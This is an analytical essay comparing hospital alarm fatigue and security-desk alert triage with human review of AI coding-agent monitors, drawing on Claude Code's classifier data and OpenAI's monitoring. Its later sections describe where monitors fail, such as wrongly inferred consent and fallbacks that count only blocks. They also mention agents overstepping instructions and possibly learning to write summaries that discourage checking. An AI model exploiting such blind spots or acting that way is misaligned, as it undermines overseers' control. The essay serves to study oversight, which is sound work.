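Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children, half of them in intensive care and half on an ordinary ward. They timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. They compared this response time with the number of alarms from the same child in the previous two hours that had needed no action.

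| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, quick and slow responses alike took longer as needless alarms increased. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but after 80 or more needless alarms the slowest quarter of responses took nearly an hour or longer. In a statistical model, overall response times in the group with the most needless alarms were about three times those in the group with the fewest in intensive care, and about twice as long on the ward.

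Alarm fatigue is one of several possible explanations for this. The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were. The highest groups contained only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward. A nurse who has just had 80 needless alarms from one child also has good reason to expect the next to be needless. Only 13% of the alarms about patients' condition needed action in intensive care, and 1% on the ward. To separate fatigue from a sensible judgement about one child, the team would have had to show that nurses also slowed down for their other patients.

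In a larger study, *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2017) analysed 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 children. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 50 of the 11,745 alarms (0.4%) needed action and that the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, nurses responded fastest when they were early in their shift, had less than a year's experience, had only one patient, had already had an alarm that needed intervention, or heard an alarm for a lethal heart rhythm. That list doesn't include recent exposure to needless alarms, so it doesn't support the 2015 result.

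The slowdown over a shift resembles the reviewer fatigue in the FALCON simulations, but those simulations assumed that accuracy falls, while the video study measured speed. New nurses may have responded faster because experienced nurses had stopped taking alarms seriously, or because they were better at telling which alarms could wait.

Nurses in a Dutch neonatal unit chose which alarms could wait. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, filmed the rooms of ten premature infants and captured 5,451 critical alarms. When no nurse was in the room, one came within 90 seconds for only 26% of the alarms. But the nurses carried devices that displayed each critical alarm, and half of the low-oxygen alarms ended within 10 seconds. The odds of a response rose by 15% for every 20 seconds an alarm lasted.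 Nurses were more likely to come for a slow heartbeat than for low oxygen, and came sooner to unstable infants than to chronically ill ones.

Joshi and colleagues didn't test whether earlier alarms slowed later responses. Their figures for individual infants show no obvious pattern, but ten infants are too few to establish whether there is one. Nurses came within 90 seconds for 8% of alarms from the infant with the fewest (75) and for 12% from the infant with the most (1,573).

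The Swedish study covers far more alarms but measures how long staff took to confirm an alarm on the monitor. The median was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. It rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour at high severity, and for every 4.8 at low severity. If a department went from 120 alarms an hour, or one every 30 seconds, to 240 and the trend held, staff would take about one second longer to confirm a high-severity alarm and about 25 seconds longer to confirm a low-severity one.

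These increases are small, but the study could easily have missed a larger effect on individual nurses. Staffing rose and fell with the number of alarms, so the number per nurse, which Johansson and colleagues didn't measure, may have changed little. They also modelled the median, which would hide a pattern like the one in the children's ward, where only the slowest responses got much slower. Staff had to press a button at the bedside to confirm high-severity alarms, so someone did go to the patient but may not have examined them.

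In both the 2017 video study and the Swedish departments, staff responded fastest to the alarms labelled most serious. In Sweden, a heavier load further delayed responses to less serious alarms. Severity labels might also help an overseer of an AI monitor respond fastest to the most serious alarms, provided the top label is usually right, as it was in the chemical-plant experiment with red and amber alarms.

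### Why surveys give a darker picture

*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies, most of them quantitative. In one, by Lewandowska and colleagues, 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. In another, 87% said alarms interfered with their ability to work. The reviewers included studies regardless of quality.

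These are percentages of nurses, while the video studies and monitor logs count alarms. At Drew's rate, a nurse with two patients hears about 187 alarms in a 12-hour shift. If every nurse worked three such shifts a week and ignored one alarm each week, all of them could truthfully say in a survey that they ignore alarms, yet a log would show that they had responded to 99.8%.

Nurses are sometimes right to silence or ignore an alarm, such as when they have looked at the patient and found the alarm to be false, or when oxygen dips for only ten seconds. A survey question about "silencing or ignoring" alarms groups these cases with real neglect. Nurses answering the survey must also name the cause of their own behaviour, which they may not know.

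The recorded times have the opposite weakness, because a nurse can visit quickly or press a button without paying attention. Nurses may also behave better on camera. Four of the 36 nurses in the 2015 study said they had responded faster because they were being filmed.

Nurses' survey answers and the video evidence agree more closely when the question is specific. In the Dutch unit, 23% of nurses said they go straight to the room when a critical alarm sounds, and the video showed a response within 90 seconds to 26% of alarms in rooms without a nurse. The first figure is a share of nurses and the second a share of alarms, so they needn't have matched, but the nurses evidently weren't hiding that they don't respond to most alarms immediately. The same nurses considered most critical alarms relevant and didn't feel they received more than they could handle.

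Staff may report little fatigue because they have stopped relying on alerts. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some staff gave this as the reason that useless alerts from their records system didn't tire them. If a company surveyed its reviewers about fatigue, those who no longer read the flags could also report little of it.

### Drug warnings and reminders

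Electronic health records also interrupt clinicians with alerts, for example when a new prescription might interact with another drug. Researchers can count how often clinicians accept the advice in these alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reports such counts for 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years. The records contained 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies, and 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care such as vaccinations.

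The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance fell by 10% of its previous value for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, and by 30% for each additional reminder per visit.

The study doesn't prove that repetition caused the refusals. If a clinician declines a reminder, the system may well show it again at the next visit, so refusals can cause repeats. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and didn't vary the number of repeats, so they can't tell how much of the association arises this way.

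Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings. Repeated warnings were again associated with lower acceptance, but after adjustment for other factors the association could have been due to chance (95% interval from a 32% decrease to a 3% increase for every five points). Acceptance was already so close to zero that it had little room to fall. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of the warnings and physicians 0.2%. Nobody judged whether the clinicians were right to override the rest, so the low rate could mean that the warnings were useless, that clinicians neglected useful ones, or both.

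Two other results suggest that not every interruption wears people down. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance, and clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders. The team also followed six newly introduced reminders and found no decline in acceptance over time. In an earlier study that they cite, however, the response rate to alerts inviting clinicians to recruit patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

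Repeated alarms are the easiest for an overseer of a coding agent to address. If the agent retries a command that a reviewer has already judged harmless, the system could reuse that decision instead of asking again. It would need to check that the command and its circumstances are the same, or an attacker could get a harmless version approved and then change it.

### Sepsis scores

The closest hospital parallel to a safety score is a score for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The medical records company Epic sells a model that scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version after its release in 2018.

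*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested that version on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) notes that the model was also poorly calibrated. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports the team's estimate that clinicians who followed the alerts would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one with sepsis.

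Part of the disagreement with Epic was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83 across outside tests of the first version.

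Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, using a different kind of model that each hospital system can train on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare them fairly, they set each version's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

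| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged still didn't develop sepsis. If each 15-minute score is counted separately, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The number fell to between 4 and 8 if sepsis at any later point in the stay counted. An overseer comparing two monitors' positive predictive values would likewise have to check how soon after a flag the harm must occur for the flag to count as correct.

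The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, even though both had bought the same product. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could have missed far more cases or raised far more alerts than it expected.

On Epic's advice, the researchers left out the second version's scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available yet, which excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. They also counted a case as sepsis only if somebody had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so a case that nobody treated couldn't count as a miss. Tests of AI monitors have the same problem if the only known attacks are those that a monitor or an employee noticed.

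As of August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. The 2026 study is good evidence that the second version is more accurate than the first. But Epic had also changed the type of model, and all four health systems had trained it on their own patients' data before using it, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from local training. It also didn't measure whether either version saved lives, or whether clinicians paid less attention to the alerts over time.

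### Changing the alarms

Hospitals have tried to cut needless alarms by widening limits, delaying alarms by a few seconds, fitting limits to each patient and improving the sensors. Studies of the results vary greatly in strength.

Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, 2021) observed 60 nurses in an Iranian intensive-care unit for 100 hours before and 100 hours after workshops on alarm settings and electrode care. Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, 2018) put 30 nurses and assistants in a simulator with either default alarm limits or limits fitted to the patient. Jämsä, Uutela and colleagues (*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, 2023) used stored alarms from Helsinki operating rooms to estimate the effect of slightly wider limits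 and a ten-second delay. Fernandes, Miles and Lucena (*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, 2020) built a program that labels each alarm with the probability that it is false.

| Study | Design | Change in alarms | Change in response | Patient harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yousefinya and colleagues | Before and after, one unit, no control group | False alarms down 54%, all alarms down 25% | Effective responses up from 39% to 47% | Not measured |
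| Shanmugham and colleagues | Simulator, two groups of 15 | Cut from 18 to 11 by design | Alarms addressed up from 69% to 87% | No real patients |
| Jämsä and colleagues | Estimate from past alarms | Low-oxygen alarms down by up to 55%, low-blood-pressure alarms by up to 72% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Simulation with four patients | None removed, only labelled | Not tested | Not tested |

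The Iranian result is hard to attribute to the training. True alarms rose by 86% in the second period, and wider alarm limits can't explain that rise. The patients may have been sicker, or the observers may have classified alarms differently because they knew the training had taken place. After the workshops, 86% of alarms still came from monitors that nobody had adjusted to the patient.

In the simulator, staff addressed a larger share of alarms partly because there were fewer of them. They addressed about 12 of 18 with the default limits and about 9.5 of 11 with fitted limits. None of the seven removed alarms needed action, and both groups faced the same eight that did. Shanmugham and colleagues don't report how many of those eight each group addressed, the number that would matter to a patient.

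Jämsä and colleagues call their estimates hypothetical maximums. An oxygen reading that set off an alarm at just under 90% might have kept falling and crossed the new limit of 88% a little later. The program by Fernandes and colleagues is the closest to a safety score for bedside alarms. It uses clues such as an old electrode or a patient who has just moved, but it weights them all equally and doesn't fit them to real outcomes, so its probabilities aren't calibrated.

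Better electrode care can reduce alarms without raising any threshold. Yousefinya and colleagues cite work by Cvach and colleagues in which daily electrode changes cut alarms per bed by 44% in one unit and 47% in another, while the number of critical alarms stayed the same. Cvach's totals also included technical alarms, many of which come from loose or dried-out electrodes, so the result is consistent with Drew's finding that poor signals caused few false heart-rhythm alarms.

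Delaying alarms involves a more direct trade-off between reducing their number and responding quickly. Of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia in Drew's study, a ten-second delay would have removed 143. A 30-second delay would have removed 13 more, but the remaining 12, all for life-threatening events, would have sounded half a minute late. The San Francisco hospital instead silenced alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm. Guidelines say this rhythm needs no treatment, and none of the 4,361 alarms for it had accompanied an emergency call. The team expected the change to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month.

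None of these studies could show that fewer alarms are safe for patients, because detecting harm takes very large numbers of patients. Of Drew's 461 patients, 17 (3.7%) had a cardiac or respiratory arrest. If a change in alarm settings raised that rate to 4.7%, a trial would need about 6,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Filling both groups would take more than two years of admissions to all five units. A small study that finds no additional deaths therefore provides almost no evidence of safety.

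### From patients to attackers

The false-alarm burden on a children's ward is comparable to that of an AI monitor. In the 2017 video study, 0.4% of alarms needed action, while the earlier estimate for Claude Code, which assumed a base rate, was that 2% of flags would be true. Reviewers who had to read every such flag would probably let many wait, as the nurses did. A few users or agents would probably also produce a large share of the flags, as a few patients did, so an overseer should look for them before changing the threshold for everyone.

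However, several hospital remedies depend on patients not trying to evade detection. A ten-second alarm delay works because most harmless dips in oxygen end by themselves, but an agent could finish deleting shared files in that time. Fitting limits to the individual is also risky. If an overseer raised the threshold for accounts with many false alarms, an attacker could trigger false alarms on purpose to get a higher threshold.

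Most bedside alarms give no probability. They sound when a measurement such as heart rate crosses a limit, so nurses' responses show how people treat frequent false alarms, but not how they treat a false alarm with a score of 0.97. Sepsis models produce a score, but the validation studies tested its accuracy, not how clinicians responded to it.

Nurses can also check an alarm by looking at the patient. If an alarm signals a stopped heart but the child is pink, breathing and playing, a nurse can see within seconds that the alarm is probably false. A reviewer of an AI agent usually has to work from records of what the agent did, sometimes with the agent's own explanation, and checking them can take minutes. Patients who deteriorate without an alarm also tend to become visibly ill, whereas an attack that a monitor misses may leave no noticeable sign.

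## Field evidence from security desks and AI coding agents

Many organisations run a security operations centre, a team of analysts who watch the computer network and decide which alerts to investigate. This work resembles reviewing an AI monitor's flags more than nursing does, because some of the people who set off the alerts are trying to avoid detection. Fixed rules produce most of the alerts, sometimes with a severity label, and few alerts include a probability.

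### How analysts decide what is false

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 at seven centres, five of them in Britain. Software combines records from many machines into an alarm, and an analyst then looks for an innocent explanation. To do this, the analyst needs to know what is normal on that network. One team investigated a large amount of unfamiliar traffic before learning that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them. Analysts who monitor a client's network from outside often lack its diagrams and logs. They also tend to pass doubtful alarms on to the client, partly because they fear being blamed for missing something.

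The 99% in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false. Alahmadi and colleagues found that most of these false alarms were benign triggers, in which a rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate. For example, one client sells a product called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off because it also catches real attacks. A coding agent's monitor produces a benign trigger when it flags the agent for deleting shared branches that the user asked it to delete.

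In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often raise false alarms. Five agreed that their tools often miss attacks, and nine had no view. Analysts may never learn of a miss, so their opinions about misses are weaker evidence. Their estimates of how many investigated alerts were real threats also varied widely, with one saying 1 in 100 and another 50 in 200. The researchers reached participants through senior managers rather than by random sampling, so the study is better evidence of how analysts work than of how often alarms are false.

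Alahmadi and colleagues also describe the theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target in 2013. A new detection tool flagged the attackers' malware, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to a second team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The tool could have deleted the malware by itself, but Target's staff had turned that function off. According to the paper, most centres avoid automatic responses because a false alarm could disrupt the business. Distrust of the alarms had therefore left Target relying on its staff to remove the malware.

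### Four years of alerts at one centre

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues studied a log of 115.6 million network alerts instead of analysts' opinions. The alerts came from a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois and ran from April 2018 to July 2022. The team also had the centre's own reports on 11 successful attacks in that period.

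Only 0.01% of the alerts belonged to a successful attack. At least 27% recorded attempts that failed, and 49% were benign triggers. The share of correct alerts therefore depends heavily on the definition:

| What counts as a correct alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Part of a successful attack | 0.01% |
| Part of any attack, successful or not | At least 27% |
| Any event that the rule was right to match | About 76% |

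A company that reports its AI monitor's positive predictive value faces the same choice when the monitor flags a planted instruction that the agent would have ignored anyway. The company can count the flag as a success or as a waste of a reviewer's time.

The centre had nine staff and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. At Erbacher's pace of twelve alerts an hour, nine people working eight hours could read 864, or less than 4% of the alerts on the quietest day. From 2020, a router handled some alerts automatically, for instance by blocking an address.

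Analysts could cope partly because one attack can produce many alerts. In November 2021 an attacker broke into a misconfigured database server and used it to scan other machines. The attack produced 1,101 alerts, 1,069 of them for login attempts, so the analysts could have ignored nearly all the alerts and still caught the attack. An AI agent can do damage with one command, so a reviewer gets only one flag to notice.

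The attack reports also provide a rough miss rate, which the hospital alarm studies could not. The network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 attacks, or 36% (95% interval 11% to 69%). This rate excludes attacks that nobody discovered. The centre also runs an unusually open network for outside researchers, so its figures may not apply to a private company.

### Right decisions, wrong reasons

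*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 working analysts on six real cases from their own centre. The analysts had their usual tools and about five minutes per case, which matches Erbacher's pace. They had to decide whether each alarm was true and explain why.

The analysts decided correctly 60 times out of 72, or 83%. But four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who dismissed everything would have scored 67%. On the two real threats, they were right in 19 of 24 judgements. They got four of the other five wrong and left one blank, even though they knew this was an exercise.

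Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a correct explanation. In one case, 11 analysts recognised harmless traffic from software developers, but only one could say why it was harmless. On the real threats, some analysts gave the alert's name or text as their reason for believing it, which would be just as much a reason to believe a false alarm.

Confidence was a poor guide to the quality of the explanations. One of the three weakest analysts finished in 18 of the 30 minutes, felt very sure, and had not looked at details such as addresses and domains. Another rated their own skill as low but gave several good explanations. Twelve people are too few to measure how confidence and quality are related. The answer key also has a doubtful entry. The paper's table lists one case as an obvious false alarm, but a footnote labels it a true alarm because that machine should never have produced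 such traffic.

A company that records only whether its reviewers approved or blocked a command can't tell whether they understood it. Asking reviewers to write down their reasons for a sample of decisions would help, especially if they aren't allowed to reuse the monitor's wording.

### Literature reviews and vendor reports

Most research on security analysts relies on what they say about their work. Moosmann and colleagues searched two decades of literature and found 55 papers with user studies. Of these, 34 used interviews and only seven had people carry out a task. They cite a 2025 review by Tariq and colleagues in *ACM Computing Surveys* for the claim that alert fatigue makes analysts less efficient. Interviews can show that analysts feel worn down by false alarms, but not how many more attacks they miss as a result.

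Tools that filter alerts have been studied more. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) covers 87 core studies. However, *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2025) criticises this field's heavy reliance on proprietary data, which outsiders can't check.

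Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* reports a survey by Vectra in which security staff blamed false alarms for burnout and missed threats. Vectra sells threat detection, so it benefits if buyers are unhappy with their current tools.

A report from the vendor Intezer has more data but is hard to interpret. In the post *Alert fatigue is costing you*, Schonberg (2026), the company's product marketing manager, reports that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents in 25 million alerts began as low-severity or informational alerts, and estimates that a typical organisation with 450,000 alerts a year overlooks about 50 real threats this way. If 50 threats are 1% of the total, that organisation has about 5,000 incidents a year, or 14 a day. The Illinois centre knew of 11 successful attacks in four years, so Intezer must be counting much smaller events.

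The post also describes one of its figures in two ways. It first says that nearly 2% of incidents on laptops, servers and similar devices began as low-severity alerts, and later that 1.9% of low-severity alerts on those devices were incidents. These two shares can be very different. If the first description is right, severity labels work well, because about 98% of those incidents began with a higher label. Intezer, which sells a service that investigates every alert, argues in the post that nobody should rely on such labels.

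### How users answer permission prompts

Someone who uses a coding agent does similar work to a security analyst, usually without the training. The agent asks for permission before it runs a command, unless the user changes the settings or an automatic check takes over. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 97% of these prompts, up from 93% in an earlier post. By contrast, they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting a task.

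Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click without reading, but the figure alone can't establish that. If 1 command in 10,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who cared only about safety would approve 99.99%. The contrast with plans is more informative because it suggests that people engage when a decision is larger and less frequent. But a user may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people notice danger.

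Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were very broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off entirely.

Other companies describe the same problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Perplexity and Anthropic named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in responses to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. These are opinions from companies that sell agents. Under Microsoft's rule, a harmful action that a monitor confidently scored as safe would reach a reviewer only if someone had listed the action as high-impact.

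### A test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic then tested how often people stop a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with Claude Code in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran its classifier, the monitor behind the product's "auto mode", on the same commands.

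The testers refused 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic's counts are detailed enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| All | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A system that stopped every command that either the tester refused or the classifier blocked would have caught 943, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where their refusals would have added to the catch rate.

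Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change. Nurses also responded more slowly after many needless alarms, and Turan's simulation assumed a similar decline. But Turan's simulated reviewer starts out perfect, whereas these testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands before they had much time to tire. Even if they had refused at the early rate throughout, their overall refusal rate would have risen only from 13.6% to 17%.

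Something other than fatigue may explain the decline. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If the position wasn't random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start. Someone who has just seen 50 harmless commands also has some reason to expect another.

### How far the comparison holds

The paid testers lacked a user's main advantage, which is knowing what they meant, because they were working on someone else's exercise. According to an earlier Anthropic post, the classifier missed 17% of the 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change knows immediately that they haven't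 agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

Some of those 52 cases were collected because an Anthropic employee had refused the action. So people do sometimes stop actions during their own work, and the classifier may have missed some of those actions. The finding that people add only six catches in 1,053 shouldn't be applied to people doing their own work.

Other features of the test could have raised or lowered the human rate. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. They knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, and real ones are often less obvious. Each tester saw only one such command, so the test can't show whether a few people catch most of them or whether people improve after missing one.

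Anthropic sells the product, commissioned the test and reported the results. It doesn't say how it chose the commands or how many different ones it used. The classifier works from more than twenty written rules about what to block, and it would have an advantage if the commands came from the categories those rules cover. The post also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in these sessions, although the earlier figure of 0.4% suggests it didn't reach 89% by blocking almost everything.

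Even so, people working on their own projects would have to be about six and a half times as good as the testers to match the classifier. The test is therefore strong evidence that people who answer a stream of prompts miss most of the obvious dangers in it. It provides little evidence about how well someone reviews a single important change, and none about how people respond to safety scores, because the testers saw no scores.

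Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the sessions and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the system flagged in each. Flagging more harmless sessions in auto mode would lower that mode's percentage without reducing harm.

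### What the classifier misses

Anthropic has published four miss rates for the classifier:

| Test | Cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that overstepped instructions (earlier version) | 52 | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data (earlier version) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands planted in testers' sessions | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Not stated | 7% |

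Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% figure includes attacks that Anthropic had already seen. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the miss rate on that set was 12% before the changes, it was about 8% afterward.

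The classifier missed fewer of these attacks than of the agents' ordinary mistakes, perhaps because a hostile action can be easier to recognise than a helpful one that goes slightly beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic warns that the 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic, so an overseer shouldn't treat it as such.

Trajectory Labs, another outside company, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and no attack succeeded. But even with permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models provided nearly all of the protection. Repeating a scenario adds less information than running a new one, so with 72 scenarios and no successes, the true share of scenarios that could succeed might still be as high as 4%. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model than those tested.

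The earlier post reports that the classifier's fast stage alone missed 6.6% of the real oversteps and flagged 8.5% of harmless commands. Adding the slower, reasoning stage reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The fast stage had therefore flagged more than half of the missed actions before the slower stage cleared them. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, the second stage avoids about 8,000 false alarms for each extra miss. That trade-off may be acceptable for a user editing a private project but not for a company whose agent can delete customer records.

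### Actions it never approves, and when it asks a person

Some rules in Claude Code don't require the classifier to judge whether the user consented, which is the question it most often gets wrong. The classifier is supposed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user seems to have asked for it. To do this, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own forbidden actions. The classifier still has to recognise that an action is forbidden, so Anthropic now has it check whether a destination is public or private before code goes there.

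Under the other rule, Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, and stops if nobody is present to ask. False alarms alone should rarely trigger this rule. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless attempts on average before reaching twenty blocks, and three in a row would be extremely unlikely unless they had a common cause. The rule mostly catches an agent that keeps trying to do something the classifier blocks.

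The rule counts blocks, so a command that the monitor confidently but wrongly allows can't trigger it. The command runs, the count stays the same, and the user sees no prompt.

Under the rule, a person also has to decide by answering a permission prompt. In the test, this kind of review stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. People might do better here, since the prompt is rare and follows several blocks, but Anthropic gives no figures on how users respond after a fallback.

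Block counts can also mislead in the other direction. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked commands has a 10% chance of at least one block even if every command is harmless. Someone would have to read the blocked commands to find out how many were dangerous.

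Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on three plans, although the August figures come only from Claude Code.

### OpenAI's alerts

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents produces far fewer cases for people to read. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 on the monitor's first five months. Out of tens of millions of sessions, about 1,000 raised a moderate alert and none raised the most severe kind. Many of the 1,000 came from staff deliberately testing the system.

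That is about seven alerts a day, compared with at least 24,000 at the Illinois centre. Reviewers with seven cases a day can examine each one properly. But an overseer would see few alerts from either a good monitor watching well-behaved agents or a monitor that misses most of the harm. OpenAI's alert counts and its check against employees' reports don't measure the monitor's miss rate.

OpenAI has since offered monitoring to outside developers who build on its models. *Misalignment monitoring* tells them that a flag means an agent's actions need review and doesn't prove that anything went wrong. The monitor can miss problems, and it may stop a conversation only after an action is complete. Developers receive at most a category of concern, without a probability or a full report, and have to reconstruct events from their own records. The page gives no error rates. It advises developers to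 keep human approval for consequential actions, so the quality of that approval matters.

### The case for redesigning human review

Anthropic responded to inattentive users by asking them to review less often. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that companies should redesign the review so that people can do it well. It is a position paper with no new experiment.

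Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent produces commands, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them, and that the person who has to check them usually also wants the task finished. They add that "oversight degrades the overseer," drawing on an argument the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails.

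The paper also warns of a feedback loop. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success when it trains or evaluates an agent, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't document a case of it.

Most of their proposals have some bearing on experiments already described:

| Proposal | Available evidence |
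|---|---|
| Have reviewers record a judgement before seeing the agent's | Mixed: forcing designs helped people resist wrong advice about meals, but judging first didn't help with heart sounds |
| Review a finished piece of work instead of each command | Users reject plans far more often than prompts, but nobody measured whether they catch more danger |
| Enforce breaks and rotate reviewers | In Anthropic's test, even fresh testers stopped only about 17% |
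| Plant known errors and count how many reviewers catch | A sound way to measure reviewers, as Anthropic's own test did |
| Track whether reviews get faster while approvals stay constant | Untested as a warning sign for agents, and open to misuse as staff surveillance, as the paper admits |
| Separate the reviewer from whoever benefits from approval | No direct test |

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to act, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The dot-counting experiment suggests a better reply. Participants did adapt to an overconfident aid, but they saw the right answer after every judgement, and a reviewer of rare attacks doesn't get that feedback.

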